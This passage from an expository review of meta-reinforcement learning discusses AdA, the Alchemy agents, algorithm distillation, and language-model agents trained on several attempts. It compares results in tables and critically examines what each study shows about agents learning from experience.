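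Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of selecting useful ones. No-op filtering runs the agent ten times on a task and compares its scores with those of a policy that does nothing. It accepts the task if the agent's scores differ enough from the policy's, the agent's own scores vary, and the agent does not do well too often. Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of future reward are least accurate. It counts only errors in the last trial, because errors in earlier trials are a normal part of exploring. The archive therefore favours tasks that the agent still handles poorly after it has had time to learn them.

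The final agent also had a teacher, a smaller agent trained from scratch. For the first four billion steps, the larger agent learned both from reward and by distillation, which means learning to match the teacher's action probabilities. A transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when trained without distillation, but clearly better when trained with it. Training both teacher and agent took about five weeks in total on 64 Google TPU chips, and AdA was still improving when training stopped.

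### Improvement from one trial to the next

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA, with its weights fixed, on 1,000 tasks whose games and terrain were absent from training. They gave it 1 to 13 trials per task and compared its scores in the last trial. More trials raised this score on over 80% of the tasks, with the largest gain between one trial and two. With only one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

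AdA changed its behaviour according to what it found, whereas a fixed search route could raise the score without doing so. In one task, the agent had to hold a black cube that did not exist at the start. One hidden rule created the cube, and another destroyed the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations in the first trials and, once it had found the right one, repeated it more efficiently. With eight trials, its score on the last trial was close to that of a version fine-tuned on such tasks.

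Demonstrations provide a second piece of evidence. Bauer and colleagues let a fine-tuned agent control the first trial while AdA received the observations. On the median hand-designed task, AdA scored higher in later trials after a demonstration than it did without one, although it had never trained with demonstrations. In one task, AdA had to reach a yellow cube, but by itself it tended to go to a black cube in the other direction. After a demonstration, it went to the yellow cube in its next trial, so evidence about the task had overridden a fixed bias from training.

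The AdA study also compared the agent with 100 people, who practised on 23 tasks and then played 30 hand-designed ones. Median scores rose with more trials for both, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the players' on most tasks. The players reported lag in the controls, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the absolute scores.

### What the size and variety of the task pool contribute

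Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, as far as they could. The model sizes in the table are counts of transformer parameters, except where the table gives a total.

| What varied | Settings compared | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a bigger gain for a 75-million-parameter agent than for a 23-million one |
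| Variety of terrain | One empty room with 5,000 starting layouts, or 4,000 worlds, each with 50,000 games | In the empty room, agents above 42 million parameters did worse; in varied worlds, scores rose up to at least 75 million |
| Length of memory | 600, 1,800, 3,000 or 4,200 steps | Longer memory gave higher scores, especially with many trials |
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, the same with attention, or Transformer-XL, all with 76 million parameters in total | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; attention recovered most of the difference; Transformer-XL did best |
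| Choice of tasks | Random, no-op filtering or PLR | Both selection methods did far better than random choice; PLR did best, especially with many trials |

Each comparison used one random seed per setting. This is less of a problem than it was near the thresholds in earlier experiments. Across five seeds of one version of AdA, the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is roughly the fine-tuned agent's score.

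The larger pool may help by reducing overfitting to particular worlds and games. It cannot help by preventing the agent from memorising whole tasks, because each agent met only a small fraction of the tasks in either pool. The agents trained for 25 billion steps and spent 30 lifetimes on each selected task. Assuming trials and lifetimes of average length, that is about 20,000 steps per task, so an agent met about 1.3 million tasks, less than 1% of even the smaller pool. The smaller pool combines only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. On this estimate, each world appeared about 300 times and each game about 25 times, compared with about 25 and 2.5 times in the larger pool. An agent can therefore overfit to familiar terrain or rules without meeting the same task twice. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting on the smaller pool, which would explain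 why they gained more from the larger one.

The terrain comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups of agents learned from different teachers and each was tested in its own type of world. It also concerns only one form of complexity, the difficulty of navigation, which is unlike the noise in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit.

The memory results fit Kirsch and colleagues' finding that state size matters. AdA benefited from a memory of 4,200 steps even in lifetimes of 1,500 steps. Bauer and colleagues infer that a transformer more easily uses activations it has stored directly than older information that has to pass up through its layers.

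### Where the agent stops adapting

AdA was trained on at most six trials and stopped improving after 13 trials. Bauer and colleagues then trained a version with four times as much memory on up to 24 trials, and it continued to improve over lifetimes of more than half an hour. Training on more trials helped on its own, but adding memory alone had no effect.

AdA also did not use the information about how many trials it had. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. An agent that gave up early reward to explore would have scored lower at the start of the longer lifetime, as the searching agents in Lange and Sprekeler's grid world did. Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's behaviour may be optimal for XLand or may reflect its training, which discounts later rewards and includes rewards from the early trials.

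The first explanation is plausible because exploring usually doesn't reduce the agent's reward in these games. The agent earns nothing until it satisfies the goal, so in a first trial, looking for the solution is also the best way to earn reward. In one hand-designed task, for example, the agent has time to reach only one of three spheres, and one of them leads to reward. On the first trial it can do no better than pick one at random, however many trials follow. AdA is therefore good evidence that reward can train an agent to learn from experience, but weak evidence that it can train an agent to give up reward for information, as the bandits required.

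AdA could not solve some tasks. In one, the agent has to use one object to push two others together, because touching or lifting those two destroys them. People could solve it, but AdA failed even after a successful human demonstration. Situations that call for such a tool are extremely rare in XLand. Demonstrations also helped little when a solution needed three or more rules, because AdA tended to remember only some of them. AdA's 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks and combined familiar objects and relations in new ways, whereas the tool task is closer to a new kind of task.

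### Strong agents that failed to learn in Alchemy

A large set of varied tasks does not always produce learning. *Alchemy*, an earlier DeepMind environment (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), inspired the rules of XLand 2.0. In each trial the player has three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15. The player scores a stone's value by dropping it into a cauldron.

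Each lifetime has ten trials and a fixed "chemistry", which determines what each potion does. The next lifetime has a new chemistry, one of 167,424. Some principles hold in all of them. For example, the potions come in three pairs with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what the red potion does also knows what the green one does. Meta-training could store these principles in the weights, so that the agent only has to learn the current chemistry from experience.

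Wang and colleagues built an ideal observer to calculate how well a good learner does. It tracks every chemistry consistent with its observations and searches for the actions with the highest expected reward up to the end of the current trial. They also built a player that is given the chemistry at the start, and a random heuristic that dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 or the potions run out. The trained agents were IMPALA, which has an LSTM memory, and VMPO, which has a transformer. The symbolic version of the game replaces the 3D world with a list of the features of each stone and potion.

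| Player | Average score per lifetime |
|---|---|
| Knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scores only about 4 points less than the player that knows the chemistry, so it loses very little reward by having to learn it. It also scores nearly twice as much as the random heuristic, so a lifetime of ten trials is easily long enough for learning to be worthwhile. Yet VMPO closed only about 8% of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer, and IMPALA scored lower than the heuristic.

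The agents trained for 4.4 million lifetimes in the 3D version, or about 27 for each chemistry, and for many more in the symbolic version, so lack of repetition is not the reason. The difficulty of seeing and moving in 3D is not the reason either, since VMPO did no better in the symbolic version.

Wang and colleagues found that the ideal observer used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first because it had learned which ones it needed, but VMPO used about as many in both. A Bayesian calculation from VMPO's observations showed that its actions had revealed the chemistry, but it didn't use the information. A model that ignores the pairing of potions also fitted its choices better than one that takes the pairing into account.

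A short credit horizon may have contributed to the failure in the 3D version. VMPO's discount factor was 0.99 and a trial took 450 decisions, so a reward one trial later counted for only about 1% as much as an immediate one. A trial in the symbolic version has 20 decisions. With the same discount, a reward one trial later would count for 82% as much, and the agent still failed. A short horizon is also a weak explanation for why the agent ignored evidence it had already gathered, because using that evidence would raise the reward in the current trial.

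### What moved the agents towards learning

Wang and colleagues gave VMPO various kinds of help to find out where it was failing. In the symbolic version, its score came close to the ideal observer's when its input included the true chemistry. When the input instead listed the chemistries still consistent with its observations, the score was somewhat lower but far above the original. With this list, the agent used fewer potions in later trials and took advantage of the pairs, so it could plan well enough once it had the results of the inference. In the 3D version, this help worked less well until the agent also received the symbolic description of the stones and potions.

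The most revealing change added a training objective without altering the agent's input. During training, VMPO also had to predict how many stones had each visible feature and how many potions had each colour. In the symbolic version, the agent's input already contains everything needed to work out the answers. The objective still brought VMPO's score near the ideal observer's, with no additional information in testing. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it is about as hard as playing well.

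So the original agent had enough information, and the same kind of network can learn to use it. The reward also favours learning by a wide margin. That leaves the outer loop, which converged on a poor solution although a much better one existed. Even random dipping produces the evidence the agent needs, so this is not the problem in Norman and Clune's bandit, where early exploration lowered the reward. A more likely obstacle is that the agent must represent the features of each stone, remember what a potion did to one of them, and apply that to a different stone. None of these skills raises the score much without the others, while random dipping already earns half of the ideal score. The counting task trains the first skill directly, so the agent no longer has to acquire it from reward alone.

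Changing the learning method can also help. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on symbolic Alchemy from an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

AdA had several advantages over the Alchemy agents, including a method that selects tasks at the edge of its ability. AdA performed much worse when tasks were selected at random, so this method probably mattered. XLand's dead-end rules also penalise agents for trying things indiscriminately, whereas in Alchemy that heuristic works reasonably well. But Bauer and colleagues did not test AdA on Alchemy, so its success does not show which change would have made the earlier agents succeed.

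### Imitating a recorded learning process

Algorithm distillation avoids the problem of discovering a learning strategy through reward. It starts from recordings of ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms as they improve at many tasks. A transformer then trains to predict the next action in these recordings from a long stretch of earlier observations, actions and rewards. Later actions in a recording tend to be better than earlier ones, so a transformer that predicts them well has to continue the improvement. (This method differs from AdA's distillation stage, which copies a teacher's behaviour but not the process by which the teacher learned it.)

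When an agent trained by reward learns within a lifetime, the outer loop has produced that learning because it raises the score. In algorithm distillation, the designer supplies data that already records learning, and the outer loop only has to copy it. A distilled model should start exploring even when too little time remains to benefit, because it is trained to match recorded behaviour, not to maximise reward over its own lifetime.

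Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) applied algorithm distillation across several domains in *Vintix*, a 300-million-parameter transformer that reads up to 8,192 past steps. It trained on 87 tasks: 45 with a robot arm (from the Meta-World benchmark), 15 with a pair of robot hands (Bi-DexHands), 11 with simulated bodies (MuJoCo) and 16 in industrial control. Real learning histories are expensive to collect, so Polubarov and colleagues made artificial ones. They took a trained demonstrator and mixed its actions with random ones:

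$$a_t = (1-\epsilon_t)\,\pi_D(s_t) + \epsilon_t u_t$$

Here $\pi_D(s_t)$ is the demonstrator's action in state $s_t$, and $u_t$ is a random action. The noise level $\epsilon_t$ falls from 1 to 0 over the recording, so behaviour improves from random to skilled.

When Vintix started a training task with an empty context and no task label, it did poorly at first, then approached the demonstrator's level over repeated attempts. After converging, it outperformed two earlier models, JAT and REGENT, on the two domains they shared. JAT had trained on expert demonstrations, and Polubarov and colleagues see the result as an advantage of training on recordings that show improvement.

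But the demonstrator in these recordings was not learning from reward. It was already skilled, and only the noise changed. Vintix is trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average action given the context. If random actions average zero and $\epsilon_t$ is 0.5, that is half the demonstrator's action. A model could do well by identifying the task and estimating how noisy the recent actions were, then producing the stored skill with a little less noise. This would be task identification, even though the rising scores look like the result of a learning algorithm. Such a model would succeed on variations of the training tasks and fail on tasks for which it has no stored skill.

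### New instances and new kinds of task

Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to assess how much of what large generalist agents can do is genuine meta-learning. The answer depends largely on how new the test tasks are. The table compares the tests of Vintix with those of METTA, the agent that keeps a detailed memory for each episode and a summary of earlier episodes. METTA is trained by reward, separately on each benchmark.

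| Agent and test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vintix, simulated bodies | Instances: unseen gravity and viscosity | Close to the demonstrator, but after more attempts than on training tasks |
| Vintix, industrial control | Instances: settings of 80 to 100, after training on 0 to 75 | Close to the demonstrator, slightly lower |
| Vintix, robot arm and hands | Kinds: tasks absent from training | Some successes, but no general ability |
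| METTA, one type of arm task (ML1) | Instances: new hidden goal positions | Success rose quickly over attempts |
| METTA, sparse-reward mazes | Instances: held-out mazes tasks | Higher success than the other agents |
| METTA, many types of arm task (ML10 and ML45) | Kinds: types of task absent from training | Over 50% success |

The results for Vintix fit the prediction. METTA's success on new kinds of task looks like stronger evidence of a general learning algorithm, but an experiment by Najar and colleagues complicates this. METTA's detailed memory is a small model $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ whose weights $\mathcal{M}$ change at every time step by gradient descent:

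$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t\right\|^2$$

The vectors $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned summaries of the latest experience, and $\eta_t$ is a learned step size. Reward-based training in the outer loop determines what the summaries contain and therefore what the agent remembers.

When Najar and colleagues switched these updates off, success in the mazes fell sharply. In an arm task with a hidden goal, the agent did much worse in its first episode and had not caught up with the original agent after 25 episodes. The change made little difference on ML10, where the agent can see the goal and, according to Najar and colleagues, mainly has to recognise the type of task. METTA's success on new types of arm task may therefore come largely from movement skills that carry over from training, though its summaries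 of earlier episodes could still contribute.

The maze tasks are better evidence of learning within a lifetime, even though they are only new instances. The reward appears only at the goal, so the agent has to remember where it has already looked. METTA covered 45% of the maze and needed about 195 steps on average. Two transformer agents covered 25% and 33%, and needed an average of 427 and 373 steps. All three had trained for only 1.5 million steps, so the transformers might catch up with more training.

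Vintix and METTA were both tested on types of Meta-World task that were absent from training, and only METTA succeeded on many of them. This does not show that training on reward works better than training on recorded histories, because Vintix had to cover four domains with one network, while METTA covered only one and was given the goal as input. A fairer comparison would train both methods on the same tasks with the goal hidden, so that neither could succeed just by recognising the type of task.

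## Language models trained on one attempt or on several

A short credit horizon may have held back two of the agents trained on large sets of tasks: VMPO in the 3D version of Alchemy, and AdA, which did not give up early reward to explore. Neither experiment varied the horizon on its own. Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts did in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, where they also varied the agent's memory and how long each task lasted. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, on a three-armed bandit and on a grid world called Frozen Lake, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes.

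In both environments, a task lasts a random number of episodes, $n$ on average. In the bandit, an episode is one pull. The model reads the record of its actions and rewards, estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It gets no bonus for exploring. A score of 0 means the model does as well as random choice, and a score of 1 means it does as well as an agent that always knows the best action.

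| Average episodes per task ($n$) | Language model, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Language model, grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

The agent also needs enough memory. With $n = 30$, cutting the model's context from 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input) to 64 lowered the bandit score to 0.547. At 32 tokens the score fell to −0.052, no better than random choice. In the grid world, where each episode takes up more tokens, the score fell to 0.120 even at 256 tokens.

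### Low scores that an ideal agent would also get

The score would fall at small $n$ even if the agent explored and learned just as well, because it would have less time to use what it learned. With $n = 1$, every pull is the first pull of a new bandit, where no agent can beat random choice, so the ideal score is 0. The model's score of 0.043, with a margin of error of 0.13, is consistent with that. Rentschler and Roberts, however, take the decline as confirmation that exploration emerges only when tasks recur.

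First pulls make up $1/n$ of all pulls, so the score cannot exceed 0.97 for $n = 30$, 0.9 for $n = 10$ or 0.67 for $n = 3$. The true limits are lower because a single pull gives little information about which of three arms is best. If the payout rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an ideal agent for $n = 3$ starts by repeating an arm that pays out and leaving one that doesn't. By an independent calculation, its expected score is 0 on the first pull, 0.33 on the second and 0.5 on the third, and about 70% of tasks have ended by then. Its average over whole tasks is about 0.34, so the model's score of 0.325 leaves almost no room for improvement.

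These scores therefore don't show whether agents trained at small $n$ learned less from experience. An agent trained with $n = 1$ probably learned less, because nothing in its record of earlier bandits helps with the next one. An experimenter could find out by giving all the agents the same long tasks, as Lange and Sprekeler did when they tested their grid-world agents on 100 steps.

### Exploring without credit for later episodes

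Rentschler and Roberts removed the credit horizon by setting the discount factor between episodes to 0 instead of 0.9, so that an action got no credit for rewards in later episodes. They had expected exploration to disappear. The grid-world score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but the bandit agent did about as well as before.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random but plausible payout rate for each arm and chooses the arm with the highest draw, so it sometimes tries an unfamiliar arm without assigning any value to information. A network trained with no horizon should instead estimate each arm's average payout, without a random draw. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer's estimates still shift with irrelevant details of a long context, much as if they were random. As evidence, they tested the model repeatedly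 on the same bandit, with a different random history in its context each time. Its choices varied at first and became more consistent as it gained experience.

A simpler explanation also fits: the agent maximises only its next payout. Such an agent would switch after a failure because, if payout rates are spread evenly, an arm that has failed once has an expected rate of 1/3, while an untried arm has 1/2. Its early choices would also vary, because all three arms look equally good at the start and small differences in context can decide between arms that are nearly tied.

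A bandit with a safe arm could distinguish between the two explanations. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit with $\sigma_p = 1$, Thompson sampling would choose the noisy arm on about 16% of first pulls, whereas an agent that maximises its next reward would never choose it. The three-armed bandit has no safe arm, so its results are weak evidence that exploration in general does not need a credit horizon.

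The training data may have helped as well. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on recordings of random actions, which include results from every arm, whatever the model would have chosen. Training therefore could not fail in the way it did for Norman and Clune's agents, which stopped exploring before they had learned to use what they found. With no horizon, training in the bandit amounts to predicting the next payment from the record, much like the coin experiment. The outer loop still favours using evidence, but not giving up reward to get it.

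In the grid world, an agent with no credit beyond the current episode still has to look for the goal, because it earns nothing otherwise. This may explain why it scored as high as 0.408. But reaching the goal in $t$ steps earns $1/t$, and such an agent has no reason to leave a route it knows to look for a shorter one. Rentschler and Roberts explain the drop differently. They think that rewards many steps ahead are harder to estimate, which makes the sampling effect less accurate. They acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism theoretically and that it may not carry over to more complex problems. Even with the longer horizon, some grid-world runs never found the goal, and others found it early by chance and stopped exploring.

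### Credit for success on a later attempt

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used longer tasks and extended the credit horizon across attempts, so that actions in one attempt get credit for rewards in later ones. Its method, LaMer, gives the language model Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task. If an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, which starts from the same initial state. The earlier attempts and reflections stay in its context.

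The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts, counted from 0. The discount between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, is normally 0.6. An action in a failed first attempt therefore gets 60% of the credit for success on the second attempt, or 36% for success on the third. Later success also trains the model to write useful reflections.

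Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on two puzzles and a simulated online shop. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can see the whole board. In MineSweeper, it must open every safe square without hitting a hidden mine. In Webshop, it searches for a product that matches a description. They compared LaMer with an agent trained on single attempts using GiGPO, the best of the four reinforcement learning algorithms they tried in that setting. LaMer used the same algorithm with the longer return. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

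| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agent had learned to explore early. LaMer did no worse on the first attempt in Sokoban, which fits this interpretation because the player can see the whole board and has no hidden information to gather.

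The training objective also favours trading a lower first-attempt score for higher later ones. If we ignore the discount within each attempt, a $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6 makes success worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The MineSweeper results then average 0.60 for LaMer and 0.54 for the agent trained on single attempts. The two would be level at a $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of about 0.36, and the single-attempt agent would score higher below that. In Webshop the break-even value is about 0.33. In both environments, a user who needs the task done on the first try is better off with the single-attempt agent.

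But exploration may not be the only reason LaMer did worse on the first attempt. To keep the amount of data equal, Jiang and colleagues sampled 24 attempts per task for the single-attempt agent and eight sets of three for LaMer, so LaMer trained on only a third as many first attempts. An agent can also gain from later attempts without doing worse on the first. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper test with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer solved 47.7% of the boards on the first attempt and 65.6% within three, compared with 39.1% and 42.2% for the single-attempt agent.

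### The discount, the reflections and the training time

Raising the discount factor between attempts, which gives later attempts more weight, did not always improve success within three attempts. A factor of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while a higher one, such as 0.9, worked best in MineSweeper. An episode sequence ends at the first success, so without discounting within or between attempts, the expected return is proportional to the three-attempt success rate. An ideal outer loop would therefore get its best three-attempt result with a factor of 1, so the advantage of 0.6 must come from how training proceeds. One possibility is that success on the third attempt is a noisy signal of which actions in the first were useful, and a lower factor reduces that noise.

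The contents of the agent's memory mattered more in Sokoban than in Webshop. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the agent that remembered only earlier actions and observations, only reflections, or both.

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

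The reflections alone did best in all three. Jiang and colleagues think this is because reflections are shorter and more focused. In Sokoban, the version without reflections solved fewer boards in three attempts than the single-attempt agent did. Assigning credit across attempts therefore isn't enough if the model cannot use the record well.

Training LaMer took about twice as long, although the number of attempts was the same. Independent attempts can run in parallel, but LaMer's second attempt cannot start until the first has finished.

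### A learned strategy or access to earlier attempts

Unlike the single-attempt agent, LaMer receives credit for later success during training and can read its earlier attempts during testing. To separate the two effects, Jiang and colleagues gave the single-attempt agent the same memory of earlier attempts during testing. Its success rate over three attempts rose from 44.1% to 47.9% in Sokoban and from 55.1% to 60.4% in MineSweeper, but fell slightly in Webshop, from 75.2% to 74.0%. Access to the memory accounts for about a third of LaMer's advantage in Sokoban, just over a quarter in MineSweeper and none in Webshop.

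This is good evidence that the training matters, but it doesn't show that LaMer's agent learns from its failures. The agent may simply vary its attempts more, which can raise the three-attempt score by itself. Jiang and colleagues found that its attempts at a given task were more diverse than those of the single-attempt agent, which tended to repeat itself. If the agent had an independent 44.1% chance of solving any MineSweeper board on each attempt, it would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than the 74.4% it achieved. Real boards differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would gain less than this, but the size of the improvement still can't show whether the agent learns from its failures.

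A better control would erase LaMer's memory between attempts, or replace its reflection with one from another board. If success on later attempts stayed the same, the agent would have learned to vary its behaviour without using evidence from earlier attempts. The memory comparison suggests that the agent does make some use of this evidence, at least in Sokoban, where the version with reflections did far better than the one without them. But the two versions were trained separately and may differ in more than their use of memory.

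Another control keeps the memory in training and removes only the credit that earlier attempts get for later answers. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, did this with language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In their method, MR-Search, the model answers, reflects and searches again, without being told whether its earlier answer was right. During training, each correct answer earns a reward, and the searches before it share the credit. A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters got 46.0% right, averaged over seven question sets. Setting the discount between attempts to 0, which removes the credit for later answers, lowered this to 43.8%, almost the same as the 43.5% of Search-R1, a method that trains on single attempts.

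With the discount at 0, training still rewarded the model for using earlier attempts when writing later answers, because each later answer earned its own reward. It stopped rewarding the model only for making early attempts useful for later ones. That reward seems to account for most of the gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues report 42.1% for Search-R1 in their main comparison, so the uncertainty about the baseline is more than half the size of the effect they measured.

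They also tried leaving the first two of four attempts out of the reward, so that a wrong early answer did not count against the model. This lowered accuracy on all seven question sets but raised it from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a separate, harder set that needs longer searches. Unpenalized early attempts apparently help when a question needs more searching and lower accuracy when the first search is usually enough.

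Retries also help with mathematics, where the only new evidence is that the last answer was wrong. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 problems. It got one to five attempts at each problem, and its input included the number of attempts left. A correct answer received the same reward on any attempt. After training, the model's accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 52.5% with two. When the same model was trained on single attempts instead, a second attempt with the same feedback raised its accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.2%.

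The multi-attempt model was slightly better even on its first attempt, so again there was no sign that training on several attempts hurt the first. Going from two attempts to four added only about another percentage point. This suggests a modest ability, such as rechecking the working or avoiding the rejected answer, rather than a search that keeps improving with more attempts. Most training still uses single attempts. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that most mathematics and code datasets are built that way, and that human feedback on every turn is expensive to collect.

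### Tasks absent from training

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on new kinds of task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore and held back two: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and finding and placing two objects.

| Agent | Cool and place | Place two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no further training | 42.8% | 21.2% |
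| Trained on single attempts | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

The new chores resemble those used in training. For example, training included heating an object and putting it somewhere, and the new cooling chore differs mainly in the appliance. LaMer also did better on the four kinds of chore it was trained on, including 90.2% against 67.9% for cleaning and placing an object. Some of its advantage on new chores may therefore come from better household skills rather than from learning from earlier attempts. Success rates for each attempt would help to separate the two.

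Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, report such rates on games further from their training tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each instance and a reward for every success. They then tested the models on a maze in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and on Mastermind, in which it has to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. They chose unfamiliar games because success on variants of the training games quickly approaches its maximum, which makes it hard to tell adaptation from memorised knowledge.

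With eight billion parameters, the model trained on three attempts solved 55% of mazes on its third attempt. The same model trained on single attempts at the same five games solved 45%, and the original model solved 22%. In Mastermind, the three-attempt model solved 59%, the original model 27% and the single-attempt model 21%, so training on single attempts made the model slightly worse at that game. An attempt at Mastermind allows only three guesses, so a player usually has to use information from earlier attempts, which the single-attempt model never had to do in training.

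Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the models reached after failing. On the second attempt, the model trained on three attempts reached 4.7 on average, the single-attempt model 4.1 and the original model 1.6. Single-attempt training alone therefore produced most of the increase in exploration. How the models used evidence explains the larger difference in Mastermind better than how much evidence they gathered.

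This is the strongest evidence for a general learning procedure among these language-model experiments, because the models' success kept improving across attempts at games that were not in training. But Mastermind resembles Wordle, where the player also deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses, and three attempts are too few to show how long the improvement would last. The models also had a great deal of knowledge and some ability to learn from context before meta-training, which may have taught them when to use those abilities, whereas Kirsch and colleagues' transformers had to acquire theirs from the image tasks.

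### One answer as a series of attempts

A language model can also try several approaches within a single answer. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a long chain of reasoning into segments and treats each as an attempt. A new segment begins where the model changes course, often with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The lifetime is then the amount of reasoning the model may do before it has to answer.

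Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so a segment of reasoning that solved the problem gets the same credit as one that did not help. Qu and colleagues examined the effects in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family by stopping its reasoning after different numbers of segments and making it answer immediately. When its solutions were longer than 40 segments, accuracy did not rise steadily with additional segments and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers was often more accurate.

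Their aim is to minimise cumulative regret, which is the gap between the model's chance of success and the best achievable chance, added up over every stopping point. A model with low regret does well whether it has to stop early or late, so it does not depend on one fixed lifetime as Lange and Sprekeler's agents did. Nobody knows the best achievable chance, so Qu and colleagues add a bonus for progress to the usual reward instead:

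$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c) = J\big(\mu(\cdot \mid z_j, c)\big) - J\big(\mu(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is a segment, $c$ is the problem plus all the reasoning before that segment, and $J(\mu(\cdot))$ is the chance of a correct answer if the model stops and answers immediately. Suppose this chance is 20% before the first segment, 50% after the first, still 50% after the second and 90% after the third. The bonuses are then 0.3, 0 and 0.4, so the second segment gets no bonus, however long it is.

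On five mathematics benchmarks, a small reasoning model averaged 44.9% before this training, 46.0% after training on final answers alone and 47.1% after training with the progress bonus. For a second model that had already had more reinforcement learning, the averages were 54.5%, 55.0% and 55.9%. Qu and colleagues accurately describe the gain as two to three times that of ordinary training, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The reduction in length was more substantial, as the model needed about a third fewer tokens for the same performance. A direct penalty on length lowered the second model's average to 50.8%.

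This is a looser kind of meta-learning than LaMer's because reasoning about a mathematics problem brings in no new outside evidence. The model gets better at using its computation rather than at learning from experience. The bonus also has a short credit horizon, since it measures how much a segment improves the answer the model could give immediately afterwards. A segment that tries an unfamiliar method and leads to a solution two segments later may receive no bonus, in which case its only credit comes from the reward for the final answer.

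## Learned optimisers trained on short runs

A reward for immediate progress can undervalue a step whose benefit comes later, and this problem also affects learned optimisers. An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's gradients into changes to its weights. People usually design this rule by hand, as they did with SGD and Adam. A learned optimiser is a small neural network, and an outer loop trains its weights $\phi$.

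*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. For each weight of the network it is training, the optimiser takes 39 numbers as input, including the current gradient, running averages of earlier gradients and signals that encode the number of steps taken. It outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and subtracts $0.001\,d\,e^{0.001m}$ from the weight. The optimiser has only about 2,400 weights of its own. It applies the same rule to every weight in the network, so it can train networks of any size.

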